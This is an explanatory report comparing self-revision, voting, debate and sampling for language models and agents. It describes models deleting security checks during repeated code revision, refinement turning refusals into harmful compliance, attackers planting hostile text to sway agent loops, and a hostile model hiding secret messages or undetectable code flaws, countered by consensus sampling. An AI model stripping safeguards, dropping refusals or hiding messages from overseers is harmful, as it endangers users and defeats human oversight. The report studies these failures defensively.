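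Programs contain many safeguards that no instruction mentions. For example, a function may check a user's input before the program sends it to a database. If a model is asked to make the code faster or simpler, that check can look unnecessary.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs that had passed security review. GPT-4o revised each one ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with no human intervention. Programs averaged 2.1 security flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. When asked repeatedly to improve one program's performance, GPT-4o removed a check on memory limits in the first round, and by the tenth the code could write outside its allotted memory.

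Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test on 24 small programs in Python and Java. They used the same four kinds of instruction, which gave 96 chains of ten rounds with GPT-4o. An automatic scanner found more flaws at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. The results of the two experiments by instruction were:

| Instruction in every round | Flaws found in ten programs (Shukla and colleagues) | Chains that ended with more flaws (Chen and colleagues) |
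|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, with no detail | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

Asking for security helped, but it did not prevent new flaws. Some came from overengineering, when GPT-4o added layers of encryption or validation that did not work properly together, or replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own. Only 27% of the security rounds in the 2025 experiment produced a net improvement, most of them among the first three rounds.

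The percentages in the last column are approximate. With 24 chains per instruction, 28.6% is not a whole number of chains, and the four rates average 41% instead of 43.7%. Flaw counts can also rise because new features add code, and more code usually contains more flaws. In the 2025 experiment, a 10% increase in complexity went with a 14.3% increase in flaws. The requests to improve security are therefore the better test of whether revision itself causes harm.

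Other models also made some programs less secure. When Chen and colleagues counted only serious flaws, 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. These rates are not comparable with the 43.7% for GPT-4o, which includes minor flaws. The average number of flaws hardly changed with Claude and fell slightly with DeepSeek, because improvements in some programs offset the damage in others.

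A scanner can also miss the removal of a safeguard. In one case, the model deleted a function called "validate_user_input" when asked to simplify the code. The scanner found nothing wrong because the database queries still had a safe form, but the program no longer checked what users typed.

Models lose requirements fastest when they cannot see the original task in later rounds. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran four models for 12 rounds on 50 tasks each in programming, mathematics and scientific idea generation. After the first round, the model saw only its previous output and an instruction to improve it. On programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 started with a pass rate as high as 90%, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth round. Under vague instructions, its code also grew more than 40-fold. The tests checked the code against a task the model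 could no longer see, so the drop reflects lost requirements more than programming ability.

In mathematics, by contrast, accuracy rose over the 12 rounds, from 32.4% to 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 6.9% to 40.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the new correct answers appeared after round seven, so many rounds of revision are not harmful in themselves. Asking the models to explain each step in more detail worked far better than asking for a different method. A worked solution often restates the problem, which may be why losing the original question did less damage.

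### When revision weakens a refusal

A revision prompt may also fail to tell the model to refuse harmful requests. In 2025 experiments, Yang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B two sets of harmful prompts and had it refine its answers for up to 16 rounds, with no instruction about safety. Attack success rose on both sets. The model changed from refusal to compliance almost twice as often as it changed from compliance to refusal. It typically began by justifying its refusal, then supplied what the user had asked for as it tried to improve the answer.

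Peer debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own, also raised attack success with this model, but by less. Debate among copies of the same Qwen2.5 model was less safe than a single answer at every size tested except the largest, 14B. The 14B model did better mainly because most of its agents refused in the first round, before reading the others' answers. Even so, in one case a single harmful answer among the 14B agents was enough for the attack to succeed. With the 3B model, two attacks succeeded even though every agent had refused at first.

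Debates between different model families worked better. When Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B debated in different combinations, attack success fell over the rounds, usually to about the level of the safest model in the group. Qwen and Llama together ended up safer than either model alone, but in the other combinations, using the safest model alone would have given much the same protection. Yang and colleagues did not test a majority vote on these prompts because they considered it poorly defined for free-text answers, so the experiment does not compare refinement with parallel sampling.

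By contrast, Heegyu Kim, Sehyun Yuk and Hyunsouk Cho had found in 2024 that self-refinement, used specifically as a defence, made models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they gave their models no safety instructions. A model asked only to improve its answer may treat a refusal as an unhelpful draft.

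Other evidence fits this explanation. The revisions in *Constitutional AI*, which made answers less harmful, also followed an explicit instruction to look for harm. In the code experiments, GPT-4o introduced fewer flaws when the instruction mentioned security than when it just asked for better code. However, the two jailbreak results come from different experiments, so differences in the models or prompts could also explain the contrast. A direct test would run the same model on the same attacks with and without a safety instruction.

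### Drift often settles down

The formula for repeated rounds gives one reason to expect drift to slow. If a and b stay constant, each round multiplies the gap between current accuracy and the limit a/(a + b) by 1 − a − b. In the earlier example with a limit of 80%, the system that starts at 85% is still at 81.2% after five rounds. Its decline slows because each round leaves fewer right answers to spoil and more wrong ones to repair. The same applies to refusals if a model sometimes goes back to refusing after it has complied.

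The text itself can also stabilize. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. They considered an abstract stable when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of the text and changed the word count by less than 3%. Every abstract became stable, on average after 2.4 revisions at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature zero.

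At the default temperature, the average size Δ of the edit in round t closely followed

Δₜ ≈ Ae⁻ᵏᵗ + c

where A is the initial excess over a small floor c, and k is the rate of decline. The fitted values were A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.007. The excess therefore shrank by about 60% per round, until the model was changing only about 0.7% of the text. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared versions of ten abstracts from the temperature-zero runs and preferred the final one every time, without finding any change in meaning.

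Those conditions favoured stability, because Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to preserve every claim, avoid unnecessary rewording and leave good sentences alone. The "improve this code" prompts had no such limits. Wu and colleagues did not test code or agents, and they warn that the results may differ there.

A text can also settle on a wrong answer. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form, with up to five rounds of revision. Open-ended answers improved in the first round or two, then levelled off or declined as the models replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers were much more stable, whether right or wrong. An agent choosing between "approve" and "reject" may therefore keep the same decision through every round without ever checking it properly.

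Javaji and colleagues found an even clearer gap between stability and correctness in code. After a large change in the second round, a numerical measure of the code's meaning changed little between versions, while the pass rate collapsed and the code kept growing.

### Starting again from a fresh context

If a wrong draft pulls later attempts towards the same error, the simplest remedy is to remove it. Cheng and colleagues tested two less drastic options. In one, the model revised the draft before using it. In the other, the model first planned its own approach without the draft, then used the plan to filter out everything except the correct and useful steps. GPT-OSS-20B had these results:

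| What the model read | Mathematics (HMMT 2025) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong draft | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| A revised version of the draft | 62.2% | 33.3% |
| A filtered version of the draft | 45.8% | 43.7% |
| No draft | 58.6% | 47.0% |

Both options helped a great deal, but only one of the four results beat starting with no draft, and both options at least double the computation. Filtering was the more reliable option across models. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples to start again whenever it rejected a draft. Its accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, but by only two to seven points on three other mathematics sets. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts.

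A fresh context has to include the right material. The programming models whose revisions drifted from the original task in effect started each round with a fresh context, but it contained the old draft and not the requirements. For a supplier request, a restart should include the original email, the company's policy and the call log, but not the previous report. It should also include the current state of the supplier's record, so that the new run can find any changes made by earlier runs.

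When the critic is flawed, it may be enough to give the judge less history than the author gets. In the essay experiment, a judge that saw each essay on its own gave scores much closer to human readers' scores. This takes little extra work, but it doesn't fix the critic's other mistakes. A model that treats a correct invoice number as proof that an email is genuine will do the same in a new conversation.

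### Fixed tests and earlier versions

A fixed test does not become more lenient as the conversation grows, and it can turn an unstated requirement into an explicit one. If a revision fails, the system can discard it and return to the last version that passed. The protection extends only to what the test measures, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-5-Nano. They tried several rules for accepting a revision, then had Claude Opus 4.5 look for security problems that the scanner could not detect:

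| Rule for accepting each revision | Chains that ended with more hidden problems |
|---|---|
| Accept every revision | 12.5% |
| The scanner finds no new flaws | 20.8% |
| All functional tests pass | 22.9% |
| Both of these checks pass | 12.5% |
| The full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 2.1% |

None of the chains that used the scanner as a gate got worse when measured by that same scanner. A company that looked only at this result would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

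It is less certain that the scanner or the tests made hidden problems more common, because the differences are small enough to be chance. The percentages fit 96 chains per rule, which would mean 12 worse chains with no gate, 20 with the scanner and 22 with the tests. The researchers suggest that the model treats a passed scan as permission for larger rewrites, but the total number of changed lines was almost the same with the scanner (71,348) as with no gate (71,998).

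The fall to 2.1%, or two chains, is much harder to attribute to chance. Before each revision, the full system lists safeguards that must remain in the code, such as functions that validate input or check permissions. A revision must keep the essential ones, pass the tests, add no flaws that the scanner can detect and stay within a limit on changed lines. If the revision fails, the model tries again with an explanation of the failure, and after repeated failures the system keeps the earlier version.

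The drawback was that the model completed only 77% of the requested changes. The experiment also does not show how much returning to an earlier version helped, because the comparison of individual components did not report hidden problems. All the programs were single files of at most 392 lines, so finding every important safeguard was easier than it would be in a large system.

Keeping the highest-scoring version is riskier than keeping the last one that passed. It is best-of-N applied to the rounds of a chain, and it has the same weakness, which is that the scorer may prefer a worse version. In the essay experiment, GPT-3.5 as judge could have chosen a late version that human readers liked less. If a company has no reliable test, it should at least save the early drafts so that a person can check whether a revision removed a warning about the sender's address.

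### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three rounds without human review. Their data support using fewer rounds, but do not show that three is safe. The original programs had no known flaws, yet revised programs already averaged 2.1 flaws each in the first rounds, and adjacent rounds did not differ significantly. For code, Javaji and colleagues advise stopping or restarting if a correct solution has not appeared within three or four rounds. The same limit would have cut off most of the late gains in mathematics.

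A stopping rule based on edit size adapts the number of rounds to the task. Wu and colleagues propose stopping once edits stay below a small threshold for several rounds in a row. Requiring more than one round is sensible because, even at temperature zero, some abstracts changed again after a round with no edits. The rule saves money on polishing, but it is a poor safety check. It would end the loop even if a false claim remained in the text, and it would count a change from "not confirmed" to "confirmed" as a small edit because only one word differs.

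It is better to apply Liu and Meng's rule to each round separately, and stop once a round is likely to spoil more answers than it repairs. Easy errors tend to be repaired first, so the share of wrong answers repaired (a) may fall from round to round while the share of right answers spoiled (b) stays the same. Suppose a system starts at 70% accuracy and spoils 3% of right answers in every round, while it repairs 30% of wrong answers in the first round, 10% in the second and 3% in the third. Accuracy rises to 76.9% in the first round, stays there in the second and falls to 75.3% in the third. Stopping after one round is best, although the third round still repairs some errors.

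A company can find this point by running full chains on test cases with known answers and recording a and b for each round, again with separate values for harmful approvals. The right answers are unknown during live use, so the company has to use these tests to set the number of rounds, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the critic or the revision prompt.

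## Which pattern catches more errors for the same compute?

Even a revision loop that stops at its best round can be a poor use of tokens, because the same tokens could have gone to more independent attempts. In July 2026 Mirzaei tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

### Repeated sampling against seven other methods

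Mirzaei drew 16 independent samples for every question and used them to work out the accuracy of a majority vote of any size up to 16. Mirzaei then compared each other method with a vote that generated the same number of tokens. For example, Self-Refine with the smallest model used 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question and got 72.0% right. A majority vote with the same number of tokens, enough for about six samples, got 78.3% right.

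Two of the seven methods wrote one answer at temperature zero, either directly or after making a plan. The others were Self-Refine with three rounds, Reflexion, a version of Reflexion that always ran three rounds, best-of-N in which the model picked from eight samples, and peer debate among three copies over two rounds. The 7B model ran only four of the seven, which leaves 36 comparisons. None of the methods was significantly better than repeated sampling at equal cost, 10 results were significantly worse, and 26 were indistinguishable from it. All the significant losses came from three methods in which the model inspects its own work. The table gives the difference from an equal-cost vote in percentage points, with an asterisk where it is significant:

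| Model and test | Self-Refine | Reflexion, always three rounds | Best-of-N, model picks | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 | not run |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 | not run |

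Twelve of the 26 indistinguishable results come from methods that use about as many tokens as a single sample, so they are weak evidence about how best to use extra tokens. In the other 24 comparisons, the method used more than twice the tokens of one sample and always scored below the vote. However, these comparisons share questions and samples, so they are not independent evidence. The experiment could typically detect only differences of five or six points or more. With a stricter correction for all 36 tests, only two losses remain significant, the −14.1 and the −10.1.

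Part of the vote's advantage may also come from a limit of 1,024 tokens on each answer, which cut off some long solutions. A vote can still produce an answer when only some of its samples finish. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method had finished with the 7B model, best-of-N beat a vote using the same compute by 2.7 points, a significant difference. Self-Refine's loss shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Those 109 questions are easier than average, so it isn't clear which version of the result is right.

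Reflexion, as published, tries again only if the model labels its own answer incorrect. The 1.5B model labeled all 300 of its first answers correct, so the loop never ran, and Reflexion scored well for the compute it used because it generated only one answer per question. A company that lets an agent decide when to review its own work should therefore log how often those reviews happen.

### Counting answers or choosing between them

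Best-of-N allowed a cleaner test, because Mirzaei could take the same eight samples and count the most common answer instead of asking the model to choose. The samples were identical, so only the final step could explain a difference. The last two columns follow from the rates that Mirzaei reports for questions where exactly one of the two procedures was right:

| Model and test | Model chooses | Counting | Only the model's choice was right | Only the count was right |
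|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 2 | 14 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 3 | 11 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1 | 4 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 2 | 4 |

Below 7B, taking the majority answer beat letting the model choose among the samples by 5 to 17 points. At 7B the lead was only 1 to 2 points, which is not significant. The gap narrowed because the larger model usually chose the majority answer. When it overruled the majority, it was still wrong more often than right, though the evidence at 7B is only 11 questions. The smallest model picked the first sample about three quarters of the time, so some of its poor choices were due to sample order rather than mathematics.

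Newer models seem to do about as well by choosing among their own answers as by majority vote. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, in October 2026. Each model wrote three answers to a mathematics problem and then picked one. If the model failed to name a usable choice, the researchers kept its first answer. Picking got 186 of 292 problems right, compared with 182 for a majority vote on the same answers. The vote cost 12–21% less because it needed no extra call.

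On programming problems, choosing among programs by testing them worked better than letting the model choose or using its first answer. Each problem came with a few public examples of correct input and output. Choosing the program that passed the most examples gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while the model's own choice gave 376. Another 61 submissions failed only because the model returned no usable choice, so the system submitted nothing. A system that selects among samples therefore needs a fallback for when the selector fails.

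### Harder questions

In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that the best way to spend extra computation depends on how difficult the problem is. Later comparisons partly support this. In their 2025 experiments, Yang and colleagues gave each method at most 16 generations per problem. MATH-500 was the easier test, and the harder one combined two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The debate figures are the best of three set-ups:

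| Model | MATH-500: vote | Revision | Debate | AIME: vote | Revision | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 59.4% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 7.8% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 71.5% | 80.2% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1% | 76.8% | 82.3% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 75.1% | 79.2% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 13.3% |

Voting led on MATH-500 for all four models, while debate did slightly better on AIME with the two smallest. The suggested reason is that answers to very hard problems vary so widely that a vote can miss a rare correct one, whereas debating agents may recognise it when they read one another's work. The evidence is thin, since the two AIME sets contain only 60 problems and debate's lead with the 3B model is about one problem. Matching the methods by number of generations also favours debate, because its agents read far more text than independent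 sampling requires.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from letting answers interact. It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and compared methods by estimated computing time. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times the computing time, voting reached 68.7% and debate 70.0%. The best result, 71.4%, came from a mixture of agents, in which several copies of the model answer independently, further copies read those answers and write improved ones, and a final call combines them. Self-refinement scored below a single answer despite using more computing time.

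Each score has a 95% margin of error of about three points, so the 2.7-point lead over voting is uncertain, and picking the best of many configurations tends to exaggerate such leads. Wunderlich and colleagues still recommend voting when the compute budget is below about three times that of a single answer. Extra compute of all kinds added 9.0 points on the hardest questions and 2.2 on the easiest, so it makes sense to use more on difficult cases. The model was not a reasoning model, and the result may not carry over to newer models.

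*Think More or Read More?* (2026) found less benefit from interaction. It concludes that voting does at least as well as debate, and that self-refinement brings small gains for the compute it uses, with almost none for Llama 3.2 3B. Debate did beat a single agent that thought for longer, when both generated the same number of tokens. Across these experiments, ordinary self-refinement is the most consistent poor performer, while the ranking of voting, debate and mixtures changes with the task and how compute is measured.

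### Why a chain finds fewer solutions

In work finished before September 2025, Gu and colleagues found that parallel sampling beat sequential sampling on both competition mathematics and programming. The reason is not obvious, because a chain of attempts has more information than a set of separate ones. They tested three explanations with reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families.

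Voting or selection might have given the parallel samples an advantage, so the researchers applied the same aggregation rule to all the answers in a chain. On programming problems, this narrowed the gap by recovering correct programs that later rounds had broken, but it did not close it. On mathematics, a gap remained even with a perfect selector, so the chains must have produced fewer correct solutions to choose from.

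Gu and colleagues tested whether the longer context confused the model and found that length alone did no measurable harm. They put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code in front of each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 62.2% of the time without the extra code and 63.2% with the most.

The evidence favoured the remaining explanation, that earlier answers narrow the search. Programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote separately had an average similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.96 for programs in a chain. Chains sometimes repeated a wrong program exactly, even after an error message. The researchers also found copying patterns in Qwen3-14B's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. These patterns appeared whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

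In a further experiment, the model read earlier solutions before drawing new samples. This helped when it drew only one sample, but when it drew many and selected the best, it did better without reading any earlier solutions. Earlier work can thus improve the next attempt while reducing the chance that any of many attempts finds something new. For example, if a report on a supplier request focuses on the invoice number, every later round may recheck the invoice and ignore the sender's address.

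However, the study matched the number of solutions rather than the number of tokens, so some of the gap may be due to chains using fewer tokens. When the feedback included the programs' errors on all the tests, even hidden ones, which real users rarely have, chains caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14B DeepSeek model, but not for a 7B one.

### Evidence for sequential chains

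*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite result. Sharma and Chopra compared three, six or nine parallel runs with chains of the same number of steps, using five open models, two AIME sets and GPQA. The chains were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gain was 46.7 percentage points, for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025 (76.7% against 30.0%).

These chains differ from ordinary refinement in that every step casts a vote, so a late mistake need not replace an earlier right answer. The votes are weighted by confidence:

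w = 1/H

Here H is the average entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. The weighting explains little of the advantage. Across the 30 chain results that the paper breaks down by voting method, the weighted vote beats an unweighted one by an average of about two points. The weighting makes no difference to the 46.7-point gain.

A more likely cause is the token limit. Each parallel run and each step of a chain was limited to 4,096 tokens. A parallel run that reached the limit halfway through a problem ended there, while a chain could continue in its next step, where the model was prompted to continue its analysis and check for errors. A six-step chain could use up to 24,576 tokens on one line of reasoning. On average, chains outscored parallel sampling by about 19 points on the AIME problems, which tend to need long working, but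 by only 4.5 points on GPQA. When Gu and colleagues let models reason at much greater length, parallel sampling scored higher on AIME 2025.

Some scores in the main comparison are also higher than the detailed results support. With six steps on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scores 60.0% there but at most 50.0% under any of the seven voting methods. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem moves a score by 3.3 points. The experiment still gives good reason not to split a budget into runs too short to finish the task, but it is much weaker evidence that criticising a finished answer works better than starting again.

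### Several short runs or one long run?

Anchan and Sen provide a theorem for choosing between more samples and longer thinking. Suppose a company can either run N samples of m tokens each and take a majority vote, or let one run think for Nm tokens. As N grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the shared-failure floor, F. The long run's failure rate approaches ε∞, the share of cases it would get wrong however long it thought. With enough compute, parallel sampling wins if

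F < ε∞

and the long run wins if F is greater. Under the common-shock model, F is ρεₘ, where εₘ is the failure rate of one run of m tokens. The two methods then tie in the long run at an error correlation of

ρ* = ε∞/εₘ

This ratio is the share of a short run's errors that unlimited thinking would leave. In Anchan and Sen's example, the failure rate of a run is 0.08 + 0.22e⁻ᵐ, with m in arbitrary units. A run with m = 1 fails 16.1% of the time, and no amount of thinking gets below 8%, so the threshold correlation is 0.08/0.161 = 0.497. The formulas give these failure rates for a budget of five units:

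| Error correlation | Vote of five short runs | One run five times as long | Vote with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.4 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% | 8.1% | 8.05% |
| 0.8 | 13.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% |

At a correlation of 0.4, a vote over five runs still fails more often than the long run. The vote first does better at seven runs, where it fails 7.4% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the long run.

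The threshold weakens the case for more samples when their errors are highly correlated. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between samples from one model. At that correlation, under the common-shock model, more samples would beat longer thinking only if unlimited thinking left at least 80% of the errors uncorrected. Anchan and Sen did not measure ε∞ for any real model, so nobody yet knows how often that condition holds.

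Correlation does not determine the shared-failure floor in general, but it does limit how high the floor can be, and that limit can sometimes settle the choice between voting and longer thinking. With a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the floor is at most 3.1%, whatever form the dependence takes. If longer thinking still leaves more than 3.1% of cases wrong, a large enough vote will leave fewer wrong.

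The theorem assumes that more thinking never makes a run worse. A critique-and-revise loop can break this assumption because it changes some right answers to wrong ones. If the loop corrects wrong answers at a constant rate a and spoils right ones at a constant rate b, its failure rate tends to b/(a + b), which is the figure to compare with F. A loop whose accuracy tends to 80% would therefore lose to any vote with a floor below 20%, even if a single uninterrupted run would beat the same vote.

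### Agents and frontier models

Results on agents are newer and more mixed. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that longer sequential interaction stopped helping after a point, while parallel attempts often produced good solutions that the agents failed to select.

Yang, Li and colleagues also tested 160 office-style tasks in which agents use apps and cannot undo their actions. Since an agent could not safely run a whole task several times, the parallel version drafted two or four plans, picked one and carried it out once. The sequential version paused every two steps to review the work so far. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had these results:

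| Procedure | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 48.7% | $0.020 |
| Choose between two plans | 51.2% | $0.020 |
| Choose between four plans | 50.6% | $0.026 |
| Review every two steps | 34.4% | $0.030 |

Regular review used 50% more compute than an ordinary run and completed 23 fewer tasks. Comparing plans made little difference. These results come from one model with one run per task, and the other models tested add little evidence because most of them often failed to complete the steps of the procedure. The methods also had the same token limits but could use different amounts, so comparing them requires looking at actual use.

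The same experiments suggest that spending money on a better model can be more effective than spending it on more attempts. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three samples and a selection step got 86.7% right at $0.176 per problem, while Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, got 95.0% right at $0.103. The exception was programming, where DeepSeek's single answer was cheaper and more accurate than Claude's.

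*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compared long sessions with fresh starts for stronger agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The agents worked on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code, for up to 100 million tokens. An automatic scorer rated every solution they submitted.

The researchers calculated a standard for how much extra sampling should help. If one group makes n independent attempts and another makes m, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first group has the best one with probability n/(n + m). With ten times as many attempts, a group has the best one ten times out of eleven. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, this is a gain of 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

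At first, several agents improved faster by building on their own work than by starting new sessions. Later they all improved more slowly, and a new session became a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. On a shape-packing problem, three parallel sessions with a combined budget of 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355 (about 89%). For long tasks, a sensible plan is to let each session continue until its progress slows, then use the remaining budget for new sessions.

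*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that an intermediate design worked best. The researchers gave a 27B model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, including formal proofs and finding ways to exploit software flaws. Ten teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks that included this comparison. Collaboration raised the average quality of an attempt, and separate teams gave the system several different results to choose from.

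Both studies relied on an automatic scorer to identify the best result. A company that handles supplier requests has no such scorer when it must decide, and may learn that a request was fraudulent only weeks after paying.

### How far mathematics results apply to safety

Mathematics suits voting unusually well because its answers are easy to compare. Mirzaei points out that summaries and other prose have no majority answer, so the practical alternative to self-criticism might be an arbitrary sample, which self-criticism could well beat. The mathematics results are therefore weak evidence about whether a second draft would improve an agent's free-text investigation report. They apply more directly to the agent's final choice to approve, reject or refer a request, although with only three options, wrong runs are more likely to agree.

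None of these equal-compute comparisons counted harmful actions separately from other errors. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, catching all of them instead of none raises accuracy by one percentage point, a difference too small for Mirzaei's experiment to detect. Two methods with indistinguishable benchmark accuracy could therefore let through very different numbers of fraudulent requests.

A company would learn more by running both methods with the same compute on a set of mostly fraudulent requests, and separately counting the honest requests each method wrongly stops. It would need roughly 290 frauds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a method that catches 70% of frauds and one that catches 80%, or fewer if both methods judged the same frauds. Few companies have that many real examples, so most would have to write realistic forgeries, including some designed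 to defeat the method being tested.

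## Which pattern is harder to manipulate?

An attacker who knows how a company checks its agents can attack the check itself. The attacker has to control most of the votes to defeat a majority vote, but can defeat best-of-N with one bad sample if the scorer rates it highest. An attacker who controls the scorer controls every decision. In a critique-and-revise loop, the attacker may only need to plant one persuasive message that all later rounds read. Sampling is therefore harder to manipulate than revision as long as the attack reaches only some of the runs. It offers much less protection when the attack reaches all of them, as with a forged email that every run reads.

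### How many runs must an attacker control?

Suppose five runs judge a fraudulent request. Honest runs wrongly approve it 10% of the time, independently of one another, and compromised runs always approve it. The fraud then succeeds this often:

| Compromised runs | Majority vote | All five must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 1 of 5 | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 1% |

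Requiring unanimous approval protects far better against fraud, but it makes sabotage easy because a single compromised run that always objects can stop every honest supplier from changing banks.

These figures apply only if the attacker reaches some runs and not others, for example by tampering with one of several models or by planting text in a document that only one run opens. Suppose 5% of the documents an agent might open contain hostile text. If five runs each open one different document, a majority of them read hostile text only 0.12% of the time. A five-round loop that opens one new document per round reads at least one hostile document 23% of the time. The agent may not believe what it reads, and a later round may catch the problem. But if the agent is misled, the loop can recover only by catching the error, while a majority vote can outnumber the misled runs without detecting the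 attack.

An attacker can also target the aggregation rule. If a model reads five reports and decides which is best, a persuasive argument in any one of them can change its decision. A short program that counts "approve" and "reject" votes doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't take the runs' reasoning as input.

### Sampling from several models when one may be hostile

A majority vote needs answers that match, which long texts almost never do. Some harms are also invisible in the output. A hostile model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or plant a flaw in code that no reviewer could detect. To get around both problems, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) proposes comparing the probabilities that models give an output instead of inspecting the output itself. If several models were about equally likely to write a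 text, it is less likely to serve the hidden purpose of just one of them.

The method uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k values.
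4. If the output is rejected, start again with a new one. After R rounds without an acceptance, abstain.

For example, take three models of which two are safe, so k = 3 and s = 2. There are three possible outputs, and the hostile model always produces C:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Hostile model | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
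| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 68% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

The system never returns C, because both safe models give C a probability of zero. In each round it returns A with probability 0.25, B with probability 0.20, and otherwise nothing. It therefore abstains 55% of the time with R = 1 and about 9% of the time (0.55⁴) with R = 4.

Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that holds for any set of outputs a person might consider unsafe:

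risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

In any one round, the chance of returning a particular output equals the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. Whatever the hostile models do, this is at most the average of the s safe models' probabilities. Summed over all unsafe outputs, the risk in one round is therefore at most the safe models' average risk, and the risk over R rounds is at most R times that. If each safe model in the example had a 0.1% chance of producing C, the limit with R = 4 would be 0.4%, and the actual risk about 0.2%. Picking one of the three models at random would return C about 33% of the time.

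The setting R therefore trades safety against abstention, since more rounds produce more answers but a weaker limit. How often the system abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. In the example it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. If most of the models are safe, the chance of abstention is at most

(1 − Δ/s)ᴿ

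where Δ is the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models. Here that means the two safe models, which gives (1 − 0.9/2)⁴, the same 9% as before. The hostile model has thus already caused as much abstention as it can. If the safe models' overlap were only 0.2, the system could abstain up to 66% of the time with R = 4.

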